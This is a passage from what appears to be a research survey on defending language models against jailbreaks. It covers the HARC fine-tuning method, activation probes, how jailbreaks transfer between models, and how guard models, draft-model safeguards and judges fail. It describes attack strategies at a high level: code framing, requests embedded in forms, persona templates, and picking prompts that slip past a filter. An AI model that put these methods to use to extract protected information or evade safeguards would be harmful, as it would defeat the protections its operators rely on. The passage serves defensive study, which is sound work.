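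The kitchen form doesn't fit any of the four classes well. Plain prompts in the collection average 15 to 19 tokens and jailbreak-style prompts average 155 to 186, so the detector could have learned to associate length with jailbreaks. A long form might be as long as a jailbreak but worded like ordinary paperwork. Adding harmless and harmful forms to the training data would be a sensible first step.

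### Training recognition and refusal together

The same directions can also be used to change the model instead of screening its prompts. Chua and colleagues designed HARC, a fine-tuning method, to make harm recognition and refusal occur together. For each harmful training prompt, it reduces this loss:

L = max(0, 0.5 − p) + max(0, 0.5 − r)

Here p is the cosine between the activations at the end of the request and the harmfulness direction, and r is the cosine between the activations just before the answer and the refusal direction. If p is 0.6 and r is 0.1, the loss is 0.4, all of it because the refusal signal r is too weak. For harmless prompts, the method penalises any positive value of p or r. The formula doesn't link p to r directly, but training raises both on the same prompts.

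HARC applies a similar loss to the average activations over the first 32 tokens of the answer. It also trains the model to refuse harmful prompts and to keep its answers to harmless prompts close to the original model's.

The table shows attack success before and after training, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Automated rewriting | 0.470 → 0.060 | 0.748 → 0.140 |
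| Persuasive rewording | 0.655 → 0.010 | 0.728 → 0.040 |
| Nested fiction | 0.245 → 0.010 | 0.637 → 0.010 |
| Code framing | 0.350 → 0.290 | 0.417 → 0.340 |
| Average | 0.430 → 0.092 | 0.632 → 0.133 |

The average fell 4.67-fold on Llama and 4.75-fold on Qwen. With code framing excluded, the averages fell about 17-fold and 11-fold. For code framing alone, the reduction was only about 1.2-fold on both models, so HARC is least effective against the attack that most resembles a request in an ordinary program or form.

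The paper defines attack success in two ways, as the share of answers that comply and as an average harm grade rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The reported scores fit the second definition better, because a share of 100 prompts can't equal 0.655. A score of 0.290 may not mean, then, that 29% of the attacks succeeded. The same is true of the scores for larger models, which fell under code framing from 0.688 to 0.242 on Llama 70B and from 0.632 to 0.438 on Qwen 72B.

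The smaller models didn't become noticeably less useful. Their average scores on ability tests hardly changed, and wrong refusals on a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful fell from 10.9% to 3.5% on Llama and from 9.1% to 2.6% on Qwen. The larger models became somewhat less useful. On a second set of harmless prompts, Qwen 72B's refusals rose from 2.7% to 14.8%.

Chua and colleagues say the result on code was weak because the activations for code prompts contain almost none of either direction, leaving the training with little to amplify. The formula doesn't obviously support this, since a cosine changes fastest when the two vectors are at right angles. A simpler explanation is that the harmful training prompts probably included little that resembled the code attack, so the model never learned to treat such prompts as harmful.

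Their tests of partial versions also complicate the case for training on both the prompt and the answer. On Llama, code framing scored 0.270 with the prompt loss alone, 0.220 with the answer loss alone and 0.290 with both, where lower is better. The full method also did worst on code on Qwen, but it produced fewer wrong refusals on both models. For forms, the answer loss might need to cover more than 32 tokens, because a title and headings can take up that many.

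Someone with access to the model's weights could also undo HARC with about 160 harmful training examples. Chua and colleagues didn't test HARC against prompts designed to defeat it.

### Code, forms and access to the model

Code framing is a problem for probes as well as for HARC. Latent Guard compares activations at the end of the request with averages from plain requests, but code prompts had almost no harmfulness signal there. It would therefore probably miss many harmful code prompts, and it could miss a harmful form for the same reason.

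A probe that keeps running while the model answers has a better chance, since the harmfulness signal rose to a moderate level once the models began to write the code. A probe can also be trained on examples of harmful code and forms, unlike a detector that only uses the difference between average activations for plain requests. Training would still require the activations for harmful and harmless forms to differ somewhere. The bakery could test this with pairs of completed forms, one with a secret recipe and one with a public recipe. If the probe flags both, it has learned to detect recipes in general rather than secret ones.

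The bakery may not be able to run the test. A business that uses a model through an online service normally receives text, not activations, so only the model's developer can add a probe. The bakery could run an open model alongside the assistant and probe that instead. But it would have to pay for a second model, and the probe would read that model's activations, which may represent the form differently from the assistant's.

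Each guarded model also needs its own probe, because the same position in the list of activations can mean something different in another model, and the lists may differ in length. Retraining takes fairly little compute once the developer has labelled examples. Cunningham and colleagues found it faster to recompute activations during training than to store and reload them, and they could train several versions of a probe at once on the same activations. The developer still has to set a new threshold and measure false alarms again for each model.

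## Whether attacks and detectors transfer between models

A developer has to train a new probe for each model, but an attacker can paste the same text into all of them. Suppose a competitor gets the house cake recipe out of one bakery's assistant with the kitchen form, and then turns to a second bakery that uses a different model and a different filter. What happens next depends on four questions:

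- Does the same prompt work on the second model?
- If it doesn't, does the same kind of host text work once the competitor has rewritten it?
- Does the prompt also pass the second bakery's filter?
- Does a detector that catches the form today keep working on new models and new attacks?

Most studies of transfer address the first question, and their results say little about the other three.

### The same prompt on another model

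Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, compared models whose training differed in only one or two known ways. For each of 25 pretraining datasets, they took three base models from separate pretraining runs, before any safety training. They then safety-trained two copies of each base model on the same examples in different orders. This produced 150 models, all with one billion parameters.

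Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. The share of answers that weren't refusals is the model's score on that prompt, so every model has a profile of about 3,200 scores. Chang and colleagues then calculated the correlation between the profiles of each pair of models. It is 1 if the scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. With only 20 answers per prompt, chance would keep even two identical models below 1, so they corrected for it:

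r′ = r / √(ρ₁ρ₂)

Here r is the raw correlation, and the reliabilities ρ₁ and ρ₂ measure how consistent each model's profile is across separate batches of answers. If r is 0.76 and both reliabilities are 0.95, the corrected correlation is 0.76 / 0.95 = 0.80.

| What the two models share | Correlation of profiles | Success of the first model's most effective tenth of prompts on the second model, relative to the first | Prompts that work at least nine times in ten on the first model and also do so on the second |
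|---|---|---|---|
| The pretraining run | 0.984 | 99.4% | 75.0% |
| The data, but not the run | 0.811 | 93.1% | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 91.9% | 58.7% |

Most of the drop in each column comes from the new run, and changing the data adds little. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run with the same starting values and data order. The repeats correlated with the original and with each other at only 0.844, apparently because graphics processors don't always carry out the same calculation identically. A developer who retrains a model from scratch on unchanged data should therefore repeat the red-teaming.

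The data did affect how often a model broke. It accounted for about 49% of the variation in the models' average scores, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the order of the safety examples. These estimates are imprecise, and the data's share could be anywhere from 12% to 70%.

### How a prompt can transfer when its rank doesn't

Some of the prompts came from a collection of 91 attack templates. The same template worked best on both models in only 27% of pairs from separate training runs on the same data, compared with 67% of pairs from the same run. This seems hard to reconcile with the finding that a model's most effective prompts worked 92% as often on models trained on other data.

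Both can hold because they measure different things. Suppose that three host texts have these success rates on two bakery assistants:

| Host text | First assistant | Second assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen form | 90% | 82% |
| Half a notebook page | 88% | 87% |
| Cake-scaling program | 85% | 80% |

The best host text changes from the form to the notebook page, but the form still works 91% as often as before (82/90), which is enough for the competitor. With 91 templates, small shifts easily change which one comes first. Each template's score also rested on just 5 to 24 prompts, which explains some of the changes between models from the same run.

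Some larger leads also reversed. When one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, a model from a new pretraining run on the same data reversed the order 25% of the time. For leads of more than 20 points, this happened 9% of the time. Someone who tests a single model and reports which attack is the most dangerous may mostly be describing that model's pretraining run.

The 92% is also less impressive than it looks, because the ratio would be well above zero even if the two models' profiles were unrelated. The second model would still fail on the first one's best prompts about as often as on any others. Since the average score was 0.528 and no score can exceed 1, the ratio would be at least about 53%.

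Chang and colleagues also estimated how strong each template was and how hard each request was to refuse, then subtracted both effects. This widened the gap in correlation between models from the same run and models from different runs from 0.210 to 0.525. Runs therefore differ most in which templates work with which requests. An embedded template is tied unusually closely to its request, so it might transfer less reliably than a fixed one, but this is speculative because the prompts in that analysis pasted requests into existing templates.

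The models were also very small by current standards. The gap was slightly larger at 150 and 300 million parameters than at one billion. That is no reason to expect the gap to vanish in larger models, but it doesn't rule that out. All 150 models had the same architecture and nearly the same safety training. Models from different companies differ in more ways, so 0.779 may be too high for them.

### Models that process text in similar ways

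Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for what predicts transfer between existing models. They used 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They combined 33 attack strategies with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from every model. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave. The researchers call the mean of the ten scores the prompt's strength and the highest score its success.

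To measure how alike two models are, they ran both on 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the last token, about four fifths of the way through the layers. For each instruction, they listed the 100 others with the closest activations. They then compared the two models' lists:

m = |G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|

G contains every pairing of an instruction with one of its neighbours in the first model, and G′ is the equivalent set for the second. With three neighbours instead of 100, one model might place a question about opening hours nearest to questions about parking, holidays and deliveries, and the other might place it nearest to questions about parking, holidays and prices. The lists share two of four distinct entries, so m is 0.5 for this question. Few pairs of models exceeded 0.5 overall.

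Angell and colleagues found that the more similar two models were, the better a prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No pair of highly similar models had weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters. The study counts each pair once in each direction, for a total of 380, but averages the two directions, which leaves 190 separate results.

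They measured transfer in this analysis with the ROC-AUC, which shows how well ranking the prompts by strength on one model separates those that succeed on the other from those that fail. It doesn't show how many prompts succeed. The score would be a perfect 1 even if the second model gave harmful help for only three of the 10,329 prompts, as long as those three were the strongest on the first model.

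Similar models often come from the same family, so shared training, rather than similarity itself, could cause transfer. Angell and colleagues therefore made models more similar by training them to imitate another family's answers to harmless instructions. In one case, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Attacks that were strong on the imitating model then succeeded more often on the model it imitated, even though the training used none of that model's answers to harmful requests. This makes it more plausible that similarity causes transfer, though the imitation training may have changed other things too. It also means that refusing every harmful request doesn't stop attackers from preparing attacks this way, which is one reason Angell and colleagues recommend external classifiers.

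In *One Leak Away* (2025), a classifier used a base model's activations to predict whether jailbreaks would transfer to a fine-tuned version that was not in the classifier's training data. For models derived from Llama 2 7B, it was right at least about 75% of the time. Together with the 0.984 correlation between models from one pretraining run, this suggests that many attacks on a public model will also work on fine-tuned versions of it.

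Applying the similarity measure to Chang and colleagues' models could show whether it overestimates transfer between them. It might, because separate runs on the same data could look very similar on harmless instructions and still refuse different prompts.

### Which kinds of template carry over

A competitor who is willing to rewrite the form only needs the general method to transfer. The later version of Angell and colleagues' paper, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, adds that persona-style jailbreaks transfer far more often than cipher-based prompts. According to the paper, this is because natural-language attacks exploit something models share, whereas ciphers depend on the quirks of one model. Ciphers may also transfer less often simply because a model that can't decode a cipher can't answer the request.

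On either account, a kitchen form should transfer better than a cipher, because any capable model can read it. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) is consistent with this, reporting that attacks that directly change a model's internal representations jailbroke the language models they targeted but failed on others. Such a change may have no meaning in another model's representations, whereas most models will interpret a column headed "grams" in much the same way.

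Some results from earlier sections show that the method of embedding requests in host texts works on more than one model. The code attack in the HARC experiments worked on both Llama and Qwen models, and rewriting coding requests as specifications reduced refusals in five small models. Neither result shows whether the same individual prompts worked on each model.

*Researchers Find Easy Way to Jailbreak Every Major AI* (Tangermann, 2025) reported the security firm HiddenLayer's claim that one prompt styled as a policy file jailbroke almost all the leading models of the time. Newer models have since replaced them.

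### The other system's filter

Chang and colleagues and Angell and colleagues tested models without external filters. An attack on a complete product has to get past the filter as well, so its success rate is

S = (1 − d) × a

where d is the share of attack prompts that the filter stops and a is the share of the remaining prompts that draw out harmful help. Suppose versions of the kitchen form succeed 80% of the time on both bakeries' models. If the first bakery's filter stops 10% of them, the competitor succeeds in 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of attempts. If the second bakery's filter stops 95%, the figure is 4%. A study of the two models alone would report perfect transfer.

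Filters vary at least as much as models do. When Xin and colleagues compared six filters, one attack that used code completion got all of its prompts past one filter and none past two others. But two businesses that use the same guard model with the same threshold will miss the same attacks, whichever models they protect. A competitor who finds a form that passes the first bakery's guard knows it will pass the second's.

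### A safeguard that relies on transfer

Defenders can use transfer too. If prompts that break a large model often break small ones, a developer can test each prompt on a small model first. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) built a safeguard on this idea in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*.

1. A small draft model writes 20 answers to the incoming prompt.
2. A guard model, Llama Guard 2, judges each answer together with the prompt. The system also treats a refusal by the draft model as a sign of harm.
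3. The system blocks the prompt if more than 15% of the drafts count as unsafe, which means at least four of the 20.
4. Otherwise it passes the prompt to the large model. The user never sees the drafts.

For the kitchen form, the draft model wouldn't need the recipe. If it filled the column with invented weights, a guard given the bakery's rule could flag the result, much as an exchange classifier would. But a small draft model may fail to put a fragmented request together, which would leave the guard nothing to flag.

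The threshold matters because attacks transfer only some of the time. Cai and colleagues found that harmless prompts almost never led the draft models to write unsafe answers, while jailbreaks did so at rates between 0 and 1. If an attack produces an unsafe draft 10% of the time and the drafts are independent, the chance of at least four unsafe drafts in 20 is only 13%. At 30% per draft, it rises to 89%. Blocking after a single unsafe draft would catch the 10% attack 88% of the time but would also multiply false alarms, as flagging a document for a single segment does. Real drafts of one prompt tend to resemble each other, so the actual figures would be less extreme.

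The draft models in the main tests had 125 and 135 million parameters, and the protected models had up to 72 billion. With the smaller draft model, the system reduced missed attacks by an average of 32% compared with the same guard reading only the prompt. The reduction was 57% for attacks that add optimised nonsense tokens and about 8% for AutoDAN, an automated method that writes more readable text. The average doesn't include PAIR, in which a language model keeps rewording the request. PAIR, which was part of the transfer experiments, is the closest of the three attacks to an embedded request, so the 32% average is weak evidence of how well the system detects requests embedded in forms.

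On average, the system missed 17% fewer attacks than the guard that read the large model's actual answers. The standard deviation of that reduction was 45%, so the system probably did worse in some settings. It detected attacks in 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, while the guard, which waited for a full answer, took up to 334 seconds with one model. A classifier that reads the answer as it is written would avoid most of that wait, so speed is a weaker argument for draft models than these figures suggest.

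The full system and the guard alone each handled 98% of harmless prompts correctly. A 2% false alarm rate is high for a product in which attacks are rare. The harmless prompts were writing, reasoning and general-knowledge tasks, so the false alarm rate for forms is unknown.

Because transfer is imperfect, attackers can also look for a prompt that breaks the large model but not the draft model. Cai and colleagues argue that this is difficult because the two models divide text into different tokens. But in Chang and colleagues' results, about 40% of the prompts that worked at least 90% of the time on one model did not reach that rate on a model from another run. An attacker who can see which prompts get through could keep only those.

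### How the judge affects transfer figures

Every transfer figure depends on a judge that decides which attacks succeeded. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels on two sets of answers. The first set had 400 answers, including refusals. The second had 330 answers left after its creators removed explicit refusals, and human labellers counted 73 of these as successful attacks.

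The best judge, JADES, divides the harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer on each. Its verdicts matched the human labels for 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. It wrongly counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successes in the first set and 3.9% in the second. Its developers also created the first set, which could have favoured it, but it did best on the second set too.

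The judge from JailbreakBench gives one overall verdict. It agreed with the human labels for 85.5% of the second set, but only 64.7% of the successes it counted were real. Mu's figures imply that it counted about 85 successes, of which 30 were wrong, and missed 18 of the 73 real ones.

Such errors inflate low success rates the most. If s is the true success rate, r the share of real successes that the judge recognises and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts, the measured rate is

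m = s × r + (1 − s) × f

A judge's errors can make an attack appear to transfer better than it does. If a judge recognizes 90% of successful attacks (r = 0.9) and wrongly counts 10% of failed ones as successes (f = 0.1), an attack that truly succeeds 50% of the time on the model it was written for gets the correct measured rate, 0.45 + 0.05 = 50%. If the same attack truly succeeds 5% of the time on another model, its measured rate there is 0.045 + 0.095 = 14%, nearly three times the true rate.

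Judging errors can also make two models look alike. Suppose ten prompts out of 100 work on one model and ten different prompts work on another, so nothing transfers. If the judge wrongly counts another ten prompts as successes on both models, 20 prompts appear to work on each model and ten of those are shared, so apparent transfer is 50%. This could easily happen with forms if a judge counts any completed column of weights as the real recipe.

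Angell and colleagues noticed in their experiments that weaker judges often count an answer as a success merely because it isn't a refusal, which overstates transfer. They used a stricter judge, StrongREJECT, which scored second best in Mu's comparison. But they measure success by the highest of ten scores, which gives the judge ten chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly passed 5% of failed answers, independently each time, it would pass at least one answer for about 40% of the prompts whose ten answers all failed.

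Chang and colleagues used WildGuard as the judge, and it missed many refusals. After checking a sample of its labels, they lowered the models' average score from 0.528 to 0.278. Their correction for chance doesn't remove this problem, because a judge that repeats the same mistake looks reliable. They therefore labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand. Before any correction for chance, the gap between models from the same run and models from different runs was 0.156 with the human labels and 0.203 with WildGuard's. The main finding therefore holds, though the effect is probably smaller, and the 95% interval for the human figure runs from 0.036 to 0.294. The 92% ratio for the most effective prompts is based on WildGuard's labels, and mistakes that recur on every model would inflate it.

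### Detectors and new attacks

A filter that reads only text can be used with a new model unchanged, unlike a probe. But attackers change their methods, which can weaken a detector even when the protected model stays the same.

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, measured how well a detector catches newer jailbreaks, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated between February and December 2023. They fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model as the detector on the first month's data. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

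Retraining the detector every week on its own verdicts prevented nearly all of this decline. Each week, Piet and colleagues added the new prompts to the training data and treated the detector's labels as correct. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 95.8% for the detector that was never retrained. Retraining with human labels also gave 99.7%.

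The method needs enough human labels at the start. When the first detector had only one week of them, retraining on its own verdicts lowered the share of jailbreaks it caught from 98.0% to 97.5%, at a false alarm rate of 1%. The method also needs attacks to change slowly, because if the detector labels a new kind of attack harmless, the next version trains on that mistake.

The data suited this approach because about 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from 76 fixed templates. Each template appeared about 40 times on average with different requests, so one that a detector had recognised once would soon appear again. Piet and colleagues deliberately left out prompts written for a single purpose, and a kitchen form is that kind of prompt.

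Two automated attacks that did not appear in the data were a harder test for the retrained detector. Among the prompts that had drawn harmful answers from a small open model, it caught 14% of those with optimised nonsense tokens and 10% of those from AutoDAN. A second system, a three-step method called active monitoring, caught 79% and 51% respectively.

1. It checks whether the model's answer is harmful.
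2. If so, a language model separates the harmful request from the text around it.
3. The system puts ten other harmful requests into that text, each about a different kind of harm. It flags the prompt if the answers contain at least five kinds.

Active monitoring tests what a prompt does instead of how it looks, so it can catch new attacks. But, like RePD, it needs a request that can be separated from the text around it, and an unrelated request would make no sense in the kitchen form's columns for ingredients and weights. Piet and colleagues found that active monitoring missed jailbreaks written for one particular request, and it would probably miss most embedded templates for the same reason.

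Active monitoring also had a false alarm rate of about 1%, so it has been proposed as a way to find possible new attacks for analysts to examine. Analysts who found a harmful form another way could still add it, with variations, to an ordinary detector's training data. It is an open question how well that detector would then recognise a differently designed form.

### Transfer of requests in documents, code and forms

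The large transfer studies don't report separate results for ordinary documents, programs and forms. Chang and colleagues drew their prompts from public safety collections, and Angell and colleagues used a standard set of attack strategies. Cai and colleagues used three attack methods, all of them automated searches. Kim and colleagues did study embedded templates, but they tested only GPT-4o.

*Poisoned Skills* (2026) comes close to filling the gap. It tests jailbreaks in Markdown files, a simple text format with headings and lists, on seven open models from different developers, with 270 harmful questions per model in each condition. However, the agent in these tests builds its system prompt from the file, so the model receives the file as standing instructions. The model receives the kitchen form as a customer's request, which it may treat very differently.

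Chu and colleagues tested their harmless tasks on many models, and Fu and colleagues did the same with their split requests. The published rates show only how often each model failed, not whether the same prompts worked on several models. If two models are given the same 100 harmful forms and each completes 50, the number that work on both could be anything from 0 to 50. Researchers could measure this overlap by comparing the answers collected in such studies prompt by prompt.

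An experiment on transfer would put each request into a form, a program and a half-finished document, and give all three to models from several developers. It would need to collect several answers to each prompt, because a model's answers can vary, and have people label some of them to check the judge. Running the prompts through several filters would show whether the prompts that transfer between models also pass the filters. The experiment would also need to put each request in a fixed template for comparison, to show whether embedding a request makes it more or less likely to transfer.
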